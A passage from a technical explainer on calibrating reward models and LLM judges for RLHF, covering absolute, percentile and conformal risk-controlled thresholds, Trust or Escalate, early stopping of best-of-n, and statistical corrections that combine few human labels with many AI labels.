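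Quantiles have a similar problem. They are evenly spread for the reference policy, but as the policy improves, more of its responses beat all K reference responses and earn the same reward of 1. Drawing new reference responses from the current policy restores the spread, but each quantile then ranks a response against the current policy instead of the original reference policy.

Checking a reward model's probability calibration during training requires new human labels. For pairs where the model predicts that people will prefer one response 70% of the time, 400 comparisons let a team estimate the actual rate to within about 4.5 points, which costs $400 at $1 per label. The responses have to come from the current policy, because people's choices between older responses would still match the 70% prediction.

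## Setting thresholds when the scorer changes

Best-of-n returns its highest-scoring response even if every response is bad. A team that wants to hold some responses back needs a threshold for deciding whether to send a response to the user, discard it or pass it to another rater. Suppose a medical software company sends a drafted reply to a patient if an LLM judge scores it at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company then replaces the judge with a reward model that also scores from 0 to 1, and keeps the 0.8 threshold.

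In an invented example, doctors have already checked 1,000 stored replies. The judge scores 600 of them at 0.8 or higher, and the doctors approved 570 of those (95%). The reward model scores 850 at 0.8 or higher, and the doctors approved 680 of those (80%). Switching from the judge to the reward model and keeping the 0.8 cut-off would raise the number of bad replies sent from 30 to 170.

A score of 0.8 may be an estimated probability of correctness from one scorer and a grade of 8 out of 10 from another. From an ordinary reward model, it has no meaning by itself. Even with one scorer, a cut-off may not suit every use. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research.

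### Absolute, percentile and risk-controlled thresholds

The company's rule is an absolute threshold, a fixed number on the scorer's scale. The same threshold can still work after the scorer changes if the old and new scores mean the same thing, for example if the company has converted both into calibrated probabilities that the same doctors would approve a reply. Even then, the number of replies that pass may change.

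A percentile threshold compares a response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. For example, it might accept a response only if it scores in the top tenth of the reference policy's responses. As with best-of-n, a change of scale that preserves the order of the scores does not change the result, so the rule needs no new cut-off.

A rule that accepts the top-scoring tenth of replies may accept bad ones if most of the set is bad. If only 3 of 100 replies to a question about drug doses are safe, the rule accepts at least 7 unsafe ones, even with a perfect scorer. If 90 are safe, it rejects at least 80 safe replies.

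To set a risk-controlled threshold, a team first chooses a limit on harm as judged by people. It then uses human labels to find the cut-off on the machine's score that keeps harm within that limit. The cut-off might be 0.4 for one scorer and 0.7 for another, but both would correspond to the same human standard.

### Conditional value-at-risk

To set a limit on harm, a team has to summarise many human scores in one number. Suppose people rate the toxicity of one response to each of ten prompts, from 0 for harmless to 1 for severe:

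0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9

The average is 0.23, which hides the two worst cases. The value-at-risk at the 80% level is the 80th percentile, here 0.3. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the 80% level is the average of the worst 20%:

CVaR = (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75.

If the two worst scores both rose to 1, the value-at-risk would stay at 0.3, while the CVaR would rise to 1. Chen and colleagues prefer CVaR for this reason, since a percentile doesn't depend on how bad the scores beyond it are. CVaR at level β averages all the percentiles from β upwards, so β = 0 gives the ordinary average, and a β close to 1 includes only the rarest and worst outcomes.

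### Conformal tail risk control

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee, without assuming that the scorer is accurate. Chen and colleagues apply this idea to CVaR. In their setting, higher scores are worse, so the system accepts a response if its machine score is below the cut-off. The method has five steps:

1. Draw prompts from the population that the system will serve, and generate a set of candidate responses to each.
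2. Have people rate every candidate.
3. For each prompt and each possible cut-off, keep the candidates with machine scores below the cut-off, and record the worst human score among them. If no candidates remain, record zero.
4. For each cut-off, calculate the CVaR of these worst scores across prompts, and add a margin for sampling error to get an upper confidence bound.
5. Choose the highest cut-off for which the bound is within the limit, both there and at every lower cut-off.

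In an example of the third step, one prompt has four candidates, with machine scores of 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.7 for D.

| Machine cut-off | Accepted candidates | Their human scores | Worst human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | A, B | 0.0, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | A, B, C | 0.0, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | A, B, C, D | 0.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9 |

The machine scorer ranks B as less toxic than C, but the human raters disagree. Even so, raising the cut-off never lowers the worst human score in the set, because each new set contains every candidate from the one before. The method can therefore search for a single crossing point even when the machine and human scores agree poorly.

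The upper confidence bound in the fourth step is

bound = estimated CVaR + z · σ̂ / √n,

where n is the number of prompts, σ̂ measures how much the estimate varies, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose the limit on CVaR is 0.25 and people have rated candidates for 400 prompts. At a cut-off of 0.40, the estimated CVaR is 0.20 and σ̂ is 0.6, so the bound is 0.20 + 1.645 × 0.6/20 ≈ 0.249. At 0.45 the estimate is 0.22 and the bound 0.269, so the method chooses 0.40. With 1,600 prompts and the same estimates, the margin would halve and 0.45 would also meet the limit. More human ratings can therefore allow a looser cut-off.

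Because the method limits how bad the worst accepted candidate can be, the system may return any accepted candidate, such as the most informative one. The proof also holds regardless of the machine scorer's quality. Even random scores would give a valid cut-off, though it would probably be so strict that hardly any response passed.

Repeating the procedure for many risk limits gives a table that matches each machine score to the lowest limit on human risk at which the system would accept it. Chen and colleagues suggest using this table to make scores interpretable, but leave the theory to future work.

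The method needs direct human ratings of single responses, but most RLHF datasets contain comparisons. Adapting the method to comparisons is also future work.

### What lower agreement costs

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence openings that can lead models to write toxic text. Llama 2 7B generated 40 responses to each prompt. The team then filtered these for quality and variety, keeping at most 32 per prompt.

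Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, supplied the "human" scores, so no person rated the responses. For the machine scorers, the team retrained Detoxify on three biased samples of online comments. The retrained versions' scores had rank correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with the original's. The team used 60% of the prompts to choose the cut-off and the rest to test it, with CVaR limits from 0.15 to 0.35.

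On the test prompts, CVaR stayed within the limit at all three levels of agreement. When agreement was lower, the system had to generate more responses before one passed. The theory predicts this, because a less accurate scorer needs a stricter cut-off to exclude the same harm, and a stricter cut-off also excludes many harmless responses.

The experiment is good evidence that the calculation works when its conditions hold. It is weaker evidence about the likely cost with real raters, because all the scorers were versions of one classifier. Human ratings would have been expensive, since rating up to 32 candidates for each of 6,000 prompts takes up to 192,000 ratings, or $192,000 at $1 each.

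### Guarantees for large and small samples

The theorem for the main version of the method is asymptotic. As the number of prompts grows without bound, the probability of staying within the limit reaches at least the chosen confidence level. With a few hundred prompts, the guarantee is only approximate, although the paper's introduction describes it as finite-sample.

Chen and colleagues compare this version with two variants whose guarantees hold for any number of prompts. One uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of scores is likely to be from the true one. With 400 prompts and 95% confidence, the limit is 6.8 percentage points, so the variant replaces every percentile with one 6.8 points higher.

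This makes the bound much looser at the extremes. If the CVaR covers the worst 10% of prompts, the shift pushes the top 6.8 of those 10 percentage points beyond the end of the data, where the variant must use the maximum score of 1. The bound therefore can't be lower than 0.68, even if people rated every response harmless. With 6,000 prompts, the lowest possible bound is about 0.18.

The other variant uses Berk-Jones statistics, which give tighter bounds for extreme percentiles. In the experiment, it was less conservative than the first variant but still required more sampling than the main version. A team with only a few hundred rated prompts may have to choose between an approximate guarantee and a strict one that lets almost nothing through.

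### When the guarantee stops applying

The guarantee covers new prompts from the same distribution as the rated ones. Suppose the limit on average toxicity is 0.10, and the average is 0.05 on 90% of prompts and 0.50 on the other 10%, which concern a heated political topic. The overall average is 0.095, within the limit. If an election doubles the share of political prompts to 20%, the average rises to 0.14, even though the scorer, policy and raters haven't changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that reweighting the rated prompts might correct for such a shift, but they haven't worked this out for CVaR.

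In the same example, even without a shift, users who ask about politics receive responses with an average toxicity of 0.50, five times the limit. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) reports the same problem in a related method, which removes doubtful claims from a response so that everything left is true with a chosen probability. For subjects that were probably rare in the model's training data, the remaining text was correct substantially less often than the chosen probability.

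Cherian and colleagues show how to calibrate for chosen groups of prompts, such as medical fields. Guarantees for every individual prompt require strong assumptions, so a team has to decide in advance which groups matter. A stricter standard can also remove most of an answer. For a question about the shingles vaccine, removing enough claims to reach a 90% probability of correctness deleted almost the whole answer. Their adaptive method lowered the stated probability to 63% and kept nearly all of the answer.

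A change of scorer is the easiest change to handle. The human ratings of the responses still apply, so a team can run the new scorer on the stored responses and recalculate the threshold without collecting new ratings. But the new scorer must not have been trained on those ratings, or it will look more accurate than it is.

Comparing many scorers on the same ratings also weakens the guarantee. Each scorer has up to a 5% chance of getting a cut-off that is too loose. If a team tries twenty scorers and keeps the one that accepts the most responses, the chance that its cut-off is too loose may be much higher. Setting the error rate for each scorer to 0.25% limits the chance that any of the twenty cut-offs is too loose to at most 5%.

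If the raters change, the cut-off must be reset using new ratings, though the prompts and responses can stay the same. For example, if doctors replace crowdworkers, the old cut-off's guarantee doesn't apply to the doctors' ratings. A new policy writes different responses, so resetting the cut-off requires collecting and rating new responses, especially if training has taught the policy to exploit the scorer.

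### Sampling until a response passes

Step 3 of the method records zero risk when no candidate passes, which assumes the system will decline to answer. Cherian and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly. But Chen and colleagues recommend sampling new responses in deployment until one passes, and the guarantee doesn't automatically cover this procedure.

Suppose that on 10% of prompts, the difficult ones, each response has a 1% chance of passing, and every response that passes is severely toxic, with a human score of 1. Responses to the other 90% of prompts are harmless. With 32 candidates per prompt, there is a 72% chance (0.99³²) that none passes on a difficult prompt, which counts as a score of zero. The CVaR for the worst 10% of prompts is then about 0.28, which meets a limit of 0.35. But a system that samples until a response passes will eventually return a toxic response to every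 difficult prompt, so the true CVaR is 1.

The experiment generated only 40 responses per prompt, so it couldn't test what happens after hundreds of rejections. The safe version stops after as many draws as calibration used, applies the same filters, and declines to answer if nothing has passed. Any response it returns therefore comes from a set the analysis covers.

Counting an empty set as high risk instead would violate the method's requirement that risk never fall as the cut-off rises. The risk would start high, then fall once the cut-off was loose enough to admit a harmless response.

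Unlimited sampling can also be expensive. If a response to a given prompt passes with probability a, the system needs 1/a draws on average. With acceptance rates of 0.5 and 0.1 on two equally common types of prompt, the average cost is

(1/0.5 + 1/0.1) / 2 = (2 + 10) / 2 = 6 samples.

Dividing 1 by the average acceptance rate of 0.3 gives 3.3 samples per prompt, which is too low. The harder prompts account for most of the samples, so a team has to estimate the acceptance rate for each prompt and then average the expected numbers of samples. Stopping after 10 draws would lower that average to about 4.3, but the system would decline 35% of the harder prompts.

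### Trust or Escalate

A threshold can also determine which labels to trust. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), an LLM judge compares two responses and outputs a preference with a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the system accepts the preference. Otherwise it passes the pair to a stronger judge, and if the strongest judge isn't confident enough, the system gives no label.

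The judge's own probabilities tend to be overconfident, so the team measured confidence differently. They show the judge a few example preferences from one human annotator and have it predict that person's choice for the new pair. They repeat this for up to five annotators and average the predicted probabilities. Confidence is low when the predictions for different annotators disagree. For GPT-4 on one dataset, this method reduced the expected calibration error from 22 points to about 10.

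The improved confidence still isn't reliable enough to serve directly as a cut-off, so Jung and colleagues fit the cut-off to about 500 pairs with human labels. They start with a very strict value, such as 0.999, and calculate how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs it would accept. They then use the binomial distribution to calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. They lower the cut-off step by step and stop before the bound exceeds the target.

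Suppose the target is at most 20% disagreement, with 90% confidence. At one cut-off, the judge accepts 200 pairs and disagrees with people on 30 of them, or 15%. The upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 19%, so this cut-off is acceptable. At the next, looser cut-off, the judge accepts 300 pairs and disagrees on 54, or 18%. That rate is below 20%, but its upper bound is about 21%, so the procedure keeps the stricter cut-off.

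With several judges, the team divides the permitted chance of error equally among them and fits each judge's cut-off only on pairs that the earlier judges passed on to it. Replacing a cheap early judge changes which pairs reach the later ones, so their cut-offs need refitting too.

The table compares the method with two simpler rules for GPT-4. Each percentage is the share of 1,000 random data splits that reached the target agreement with people.

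| Dataset | Target agreement | GPT-4, cut-off equal to target | GPT-4, cut-off from observed agreement | Full method | Pairs labelled by full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 90% | 42.0% | 47.5% | 90.8% | 55.7% |
| ChatArena | 85% | 0.1% | 54.4% | 91.0% | 63.2% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 2.4% | 56.5% | 90.2% | 42.6% |

On ChatArena, a sample of real conversations, a confidence cut-off of 0.85 almost never produced 85% agreement. A cut-off fitted to human labels without a margin for sampling error reached that target only about half the time, as expected.

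When Jung and colleagues lowered the ChatArena target to 80% agreement with people, the method met it while labelling 79.1% of the pairs. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8% of all pairs. The two cheaper judges, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, handled 88.1% of the pairs that the method labelled. A version without GPT-4 also reached 80% agreement but labelled only 68.3% of the pairs. A weaker judge thus reduced coverage rather than agreement, much as a weaker scorer required more sampling in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

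The method labels the easier pairs. When Jung and colleagues collected several human labels per pair, the majority preference had 90% support on pairs the method labelled and 82% on the rest. A team that trained only on the accepted labels would leave out many prompts on which people disagree. Having people label the rest is slow at a large scale, since 79.1% coverage of a million pairs leaves 209,000 unlabelled.

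The guarantee depends on new pairs resembling the 500 labelled ones. To test this, the researchers fitted the cut-offs on responses from some chat models and applied them to responses from others. At an 80% target, coverage was 72.1%, and 90.8% of runs still reached the target. This is encouraging for a team judging an unfamiliar model, but none of these models had been trained against the judges. A policy trained this way might produce wrong answers that the judges accept with high confidence.

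### Stopping best-of-n early

Percentiles work better for deciding how long to search than for deciding whether a response is safe. Ordinary best-of-n always draws n responses, even if the first is excellent. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) treat sampling as a version of Pandora's Box, a problem in which each box costs money to open and contains a random prize. If the distribution of prizes is known, the best strategy is to find the value τ at which one more box is just worth its cost c,

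average of max(prize − τ, 0) = c,

and to stop as soon as a prize reaches τ.

The threshold τ would differ from prompt to prompt if it were set on raw reward-model scores, but on quantiles it is the same for every prompt and every continuous scorer. Jacobson and colleagues show that τ = 1 − √(2c). With c = 0.005, τ is 0.9, so the system stops at the first response in the top tenth. On average, this takes 10 draws and the accepted response is at the 95th percentile. Best-of-n needs 19 draws to reach the same average percentile.

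In practice nobody knows the quantiles in advance, and estimating them takes some of the draws that the method is meant to save. Kalayci and colleagues fit a curve to the upper half of the scores seen so far and use it to estimate the prompt's 99th percentile, κ. They then convert a score v into an acceptance rate:

acceptance rate = min{ 2 · σ(v − κ), 1 }.

A response that scores at or above the 99th percentile has an acceptance rate of 1. The rate falls to about 0.90 for a response 0.2 points below that percentile and to 0.54 for one a full point below. The system can stop when the best response reaches a target rate, or when the likely improvement no longer justifies generating another. For target rates of at least 0.75, the method needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than best-of-n to reach the same acceptance rate.

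Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect this rule, because κ moves by the same amount, but multiplying the scores does. If a new reward model gives the same scores multiplied by ten, a response that was one point below κ is now ten points below it, and its acceptance rate falls from 0.54 to less than 0.0001. The system would keep drawing responses even though only the units of the score have changed.

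Jacobson and colleagues' rule avoids this in principle, because it compares quantiles. But they estimate the quantiles with a similar curve, so they first have to rescale each reward model's scores. In their two-batch simulations, the method used 10.1% fewer responses than best-of-40 when waiting time was not penalized. With exact quantiles, it would have used 25.0% fewer.

Both studies measured quality only by reward-model scores, so they show that stopping earlier saves computation, but not that people liked the responses equally well. If the reward model is biased, stopping earlier uses less computation to find responses that reflect the same bias.

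With a verifier, a team that wants correct answers can simply stop at the first pass.

With known quantiles, a top-tenth rule takes 10 draws on average for every prompt, but it doesn't limit harm. A risk-controlled cut-off does, though the average number of draws it needs varies by prompt. A team can combine the two by returning the highest-ranked response that passes the risk-controlled cut-off. Chen and colleagues' guarantee still applies if the system never draws more responses than in calibration, because the guarantee covers any choice among the accepted candidates.

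### What to refit after a change

The table assumes that only one thing changes at a time. A new policy often changes the prompts too, because people give a better assistant different tasks.

| Threshold | New scorer | New raters | New policy | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cut-off | Choose a new cut-off from stored human labels | Relabel stored responses and choose again | Label a sample of its responses and check the cut-off | Label responses to a sample of them and check the cut-off |
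| Percentile cut-off | Rescore the reference responses and keep the percentile | Check that the scorer's ranking suits them | Draw and score new reference responses | Draw and score reference responses for each prompt |
| Optimal stopping (Kalayci and colleagues) | Rescale the scores | Check that the scorer's ranking suits them | Recheck the target, since the 99th percentile now refers to the new policy | Keep the settings, since the method estimates each prompt's percentile as it samples |
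| Conformal tail risk control | Rescore the stored candidates and recalculate the cut-off | Collect new ratings of the stored candidates and recalculate | Generate and rate new candidates, then recalculate | Generate and rate candidates for a new sample of prompts, then recalculate |
| Trust or Escalate | Run the new judge on the labelled pairs, then refit its cut-off and those of all later judges | Relabel the pairs, replace the example preferences and refit every cut-off | Label pairs of its responses and refit every cut-off | Label pairs from the new prompts and refit every cut-off |

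## Using a few human labels with many automated ones

Suppose people compare a new policy with an old one on 500 pairs of responses and prefer the new policy in 58% of them. An LLM judge compares another 10,000 pairs and prefers the new policy in 70%. Pooling all 10,500 labels gives a win rate of 69.4%, almost the same as the judge's figure, because fewer than one label in twenty came from a person. Collecting more labels from the judge would move the pooled figure closer to 70%.

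The human labels are more useful for measuring the judge's error. Suppose the team runs the judge on the 500 pairs that people labelled, and it prefers the new policy in 68% of them. The judge's figure is 10 points too high on those pairs, so the corrected estimate is

70 − (68 − 58) = 60%.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) explains why it is still needed when a judge has a high agreement rate with people. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of pairs can still give a win rate that is 10 points too high or too low, because all its errors may favour the same policy.

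The judge can even rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose it answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly. Model A answers all of those correctly and half of the rest, so its true accuracy is 90%. Model B answers the same 80% correctly and three-quarters of the rest, so its true accuracy is 95%. Measured against the judge's answers, A scores 90% and B scores 85%, because a model loses credit whenever it is right and the judge is wrong, and this happens more often to B.

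The correction works even with an inaccurate judge, but the 500 pairs must be a random sample of the same population as the 10,000. If people labelled only short answers and the judge favours the new policy mostly on long ones, the measured gap will be too small. The team must also use the same judge and prompt on both sets, and must not have tuned the prompt on the 500 pairs.

Measuring the gap between an automated judge and human labels directly has an advantage over guessing its cause, because correcting for a guessed cause can make the judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that removing a judge's preference for length made it worse at finding the best summaries on SummEval, where human quality scores correlate with length at 0.79. The correction also hurt slightly on Nectar, where GPT-4 supplied the reference rankings. It helped only when the reference labels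 didn't share the judge's preference for length.

### Precision of the corrected estimate

With N AI labels and n human ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is

(1/N) · variance of the judge's labels + (1/n) · variance of (judge's label − human label).

With 10,000 AI labels, the first part is tiny. The second part depends on how often the judge and people disagree about individual pairs. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average gap, but they still make that gap harder to measure precisely.

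If disagreement is frequent, the full correction can be less precise than the human labels alone. The remedy is to apply only part of it, by averaging the two estimates with a weight λ:

estimate = λ · 60% + (1 − λ) · 58%.

The best λ depends on how strongly the two sets of labels correlate. With the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone. In the table, the judge's bias stays at 10 points, while the share of pairs on which the judge and people disagree varies. The estimate from the human labels alone has a standard error of 2.2 points.

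| Pairs in dispute | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, best λ | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.6 points | 1.5 points | 1,120 |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 1.8 points | 750 |
| 30% | 2.5 points | 2.1 points | 580 |

In the middle row, the best λ is 0.59 and the estimate is 59.2%. Increasing the number of AI labels from 10,000 to a million would lower the standard error only from 1.81 to 1.78 points. The team would need more human labels or a judge that agrees with people more often to reduce the error much further.

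*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate. In the middle row, suppose the judge prefers the new policy in 91.4% of the pairs where people do and in 35.7% of the pairs where they don't. Applying the formula from Cai and colleagues' backward correction to the win rate gives (70 − 35.7)/(91.4 − 35.7), or 61.6%, which is within one standard error of 60%.

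### The factor-of-two limit

With unlimited AI labels and the best λ, the corrected estimate is as precise as one that uses only human labels but has 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many of them, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no better at the task than the model it is judging. In that case, debiasing can at most halve the number of human labels a team needs, however many AI labels it collects.

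For example, suppose a model and its judge each answer 90% of a set of yes/no questions correctly. The judge marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ. Exactly one of them is then wrong, and because they are equally accurate, half the time it is the judge. In the best case, they never make the same mistake, and adding the judge's labels makes 1,000 human labels as useful as 1,800. If they share half their mistakes, the figure is only about 1,250.

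The theorem applies to estimates of a model's average score when each answer is either right or wrong, safe or unsafe, or a win or a loss. The ground-truth labels must be a random sample, and the method must be unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero. A slightly weaker version holds when the judge gives graded scores. The theorem also applies when crowdworkers replace the judge and experts supply the ground truth.

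A judge that is better than the model can save more, as in the first row of the table. But in Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, savings above a factor of two were rare and occurred only when the best available models judged much weaker ones. The limit is therefore most restrictive for a new model that may be better than every available judge.

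### Debiased DPO

Training a policy requires a corrected loss rather than a corrected win rate. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to DPO. Their debiased loss is

A few human labels can be used to correct a loss computed from many AI labels. The corrected loss is the average loss on the AI-labelled pairs minus a correction term. To compute that term, each human-labelled pair is scored twice, once with the AI label and once with the human label. The term is the weighted average, over those pairs, of the loss with the AI label minus the loss with the human label.

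When the AI and human labels agree, the term in square brackets is zero. Suppose instead that the AI judge picks A, a person picks B, and the policy favours A by a margin of 1.2 inside the DPO loss. The loss is then 0.26 with the AI label and 1.46 with the human one, so the bracketed term is −1.20, and subtracting it adds 1.20 to the total. Training can reduce this added loss by making the policy favour A less.

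The size of the bracket equals the policy's margin, because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m. The correction for a disputed pair therefore keeps falling as the policy moves towards B, with no lower limit. If the policy is flexible enough to memorise the human-labelled pairs, training could keep lowering the correction on those pairs indefinitely. Xia and colleagues' proof rules this out by assuming bounded rewards, but a team using the method would have to watch for it.

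The weights are needed because the two sets of responses may come from different models. For a pair of responses y₁ and y₂, the weight is

w = [P(y₁)/Q(y₁)] · [P(y₂)/Q(y₂)],

where P is the probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses and Q is the probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled ones. If P makes one response twice as likely as Q does and the other 1.5 times as likely, the pair counts three times. This makes the human-labelled set resemble the AI-labelled one on average.

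These ratios can become extreme for long texts. If P makes every token 5% more likely, the ratio for a 100-token response is about 130, and the weight for a pair of such responses is about 17,000. One human label could then dominate the correction. The theory assumes this doesn't happen, and that Q is known or can be estimated.

Xia and colleagues' error bound includes a term for the human labels that scales with √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the AI and human labels disagree and n is the number of human labels. Lowering disagreement from 20% to 5% reduces this term as much as collecting four times as many human labels.

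### Debiased IPO

Debiased DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Xia and colleagues' second method builds on identity preference optimisation (IPO), which directly maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference policy's. At each step:

1. The policy writes one response to each prompt and the reference policy writes two.
2. The judge estimates how often the policy's response would win.
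3. The algorithm estimates the judge's bias from the stored human labels, weighted to resemble the current comparison.
4. It subtracts that bias and updates the policy, with the usual KL penalty.

One advantage is that the main error from imperfect inputs is a product of two errors, one in the judge's preferences and one in the estimated probabilities of the human-labelled responses. If each error is 10%, their product is only 1%.

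However, the weights now depend on the policy, so they change as it trains. If the policy starts writing responses that the stored dataset hardly covers, a few human labels get very large weights. The algorithm limits the weights to keep training stable, but this can bring back some of the bias.

### Who supplied the "human" labels

In most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues started with a set of trusted labels, flipped a random 40% of them to imitate an AI judge, and restored the original labels for a random 20% of the pairs. In two other experiments, a second language model supplied the AI labels. The table shows win rates at a low sampling temperature after training on the pooled labels, training with the correction, and training on the trusted labels only.

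| Method and task | Trusted labels | AI labels | Pooled | Corrected | All trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, film reviews | GPT-4o mini | Random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| DPO, summaries | People | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| DPO, dialogue | People | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| DPO, dialogue | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-1.7B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| IPO, film reviews | GPT-4o mini | Random flips | 79.9% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
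| IPO, summaries | Qwen3-1.7B | Random flips | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| IPO, dialogue | Qwen3-1.7B | Random flips | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |
| IPO, summaries | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

People supplied the trusted labels in only two of the eight tests, and no person judged the final policies. A sentiment classifier scored the film reviews, and language models judged the rest.

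The correction did better than pooling every time. With DPO and random flips, it closed 77% to 92% of the gap between pooling and fully trusted labels. Because random flips aren't systematic, these tests provide little evidence about judges with a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers. When a small Qwen model supplied the AI labels, the correction closed about 60% of the gap.

Debiased IPO closed only 21% to 46% of the gap, even though it has the stronger theoretical guarantees. Giving the human labels extra weight raised its results in all four tests. On summaries with random flips, an uncorrected offline version of IPO scored 73.1%, slightly better than the debiased version.

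None of the DPO experiments included a policy trained only on the trusted 20% of labels. The results therefore show that correcting is better than pooling, but not how much the AI labels added. The human-labelled pairs were also a random subset of the AI-labelled set, so these experiments didn't test the density-ratio weights.

### An adjustable correction in ABC-Align

An unbiased correction pays for removing the judge's bias with the noise of a small human sample. If the bias is tiny, this is a poor trade. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore let the training algorithm accept some bias. At each step it calculates three gradients:

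- H, from the human labels
- J, from the judge's labels on the same examples
- K, from the judge's labels on the larger set

It then combines them as

(1 − a − b) · J + a · H + b · K.

Setting a = b = 1 gives the full correction, H + K − J, which in the opening example is 58 + 70 − 68 = 60%. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 uses only the human labels, while a = 0 and b = 1 uses only the judge's labels on the larger set. The remaining bias is (1 − a) times the judge's bias, whatever the value of b.

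With unlimited AI labels, the best a is

a = B² / (B² + V),

where B is the judge's bias and V is the variance of the best unbiased estimate. In the example with 20% disagreement, the square root of V is about 1.8 points. With a bias of 10 points, a is 0.97, so the correction is almost complete. With a bias of 1 point and the same V, a is 0.24, and the typical error falls from 1.8 points to 0.9. This doesn't contradict the factor-of-two limit, which applies only to unbiased methods.

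B is unknown and hard to estimate. A single sample of 500 human labels measures the judge's bias with a standard error of about 2 points, so it can't distinguish a bias of 1 point from one of 3. ABC-Align adjusts a and b repeatedly during training. It splits each batch of human labels into halves and compares the gradients from one half with the gaps measured in the other, so that it doesn't mistake noise for bias.

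For GRPO, the best a and b change as the policy changes, so the algorithm estimates them from each new batch. It has to normalise the rewards from each source separately before combining the gradients, because mixing raw rewards and normalising once would give a different update.

Frankel and colleagues first trained reward models on the Skywork dataset, treating the dataset's own labels as the trusted human ones. With 1% of those labels and an artificial judge that was wrong 20% of the time, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy. PP-SSL, an earlier unbiased method, reached 70%, and training on the trusted labels alone gave 64%. The next table shows results with 5% of the trusted labels, and with other models supplying the AI labels.

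| AI labeller | Agreement with dataset | Trusted labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Randomly initialised | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

In the last row, the labeller agreed with the dataset only at the level of chance, yet ABC-Align still beat training on trusted labels alone by five points. Such labels can't have taught the reward model which responses people prefer, so part of the gain probably came from some other effect on training. That effect may also have contributed to the gains in the other rows.

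ABC-Align also did best with DPO and GRPO. In the DPO test, it used 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset's labels and reached 72% accuracy on held-out preferences, compared with 69% for PP-SSL and 64% for the trusted labels alone. In the GRPO test on school mathematics, a correctness verifier supplied the trusted labels in place of people, and a reward model supplied the less trusted ones. ABC-Align reached 72.1% accuracy with 5% of prompts verified, and PP-SSL was 1.5 to 2 points behind across the tests. Frankel and colleagues collected no new human labels for any of these experiments.

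### Routing human labels to the hardest pairs

A correction fixes the average but leaves each wrong AI label in place. Routing instead has people label the comparisons that the AI is likely to get wrong and uses AI labels for the rest. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and others, 2025) uses this approach.

Suppose the judge's 10-point bias in the opening example comes mostly from 2,000 difficult pairs, where its win rate is 40 points too high, compared with 2.5 points on the other 8,000. Replacing the judge's labels on the difficult pairs with human ones lowers the estimate from 70% to 62%. That is still two points above the corrected estimate and requires four times as many human labels as the correction, but it leaves far fewer wrong labels for a policy to learn from.

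Labels from the difficult pairs can't be used in the ordinary correction, because they would give an estimated bias of 40 points and a corrected win rate of 30%. To use both methods, the team can also label a separate random sample. Alternatively, it can choose pairs at random with unequal chances and weight each label by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection, so that a pair with a 5% chance counts twenty times.

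Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, route labels between people as well as between pairs. A language model predicts which response a given person would prefer, and several larger models make the same prediction. If the first model gives response A a probability of 0.9 and the larger models' average is 0.3, the expected squared error of its label is

0.3 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57.

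If all the models output 0.5, the expected error is only 0.25. The method therefore prioritises pairs where the labeller seems confidently wrong, whereas a system that escalates low-confidence labels would choose the second pair.

The method then gives extra weight to people whose preferences the AI predicts badly. Ding and colleagues score each person's labels from 0 to 1. With their main setting, a comparison from someone who scores 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as one from someone who scores 0.9. A designer can also favour a chosen group, such as students who want hints rather than answers.

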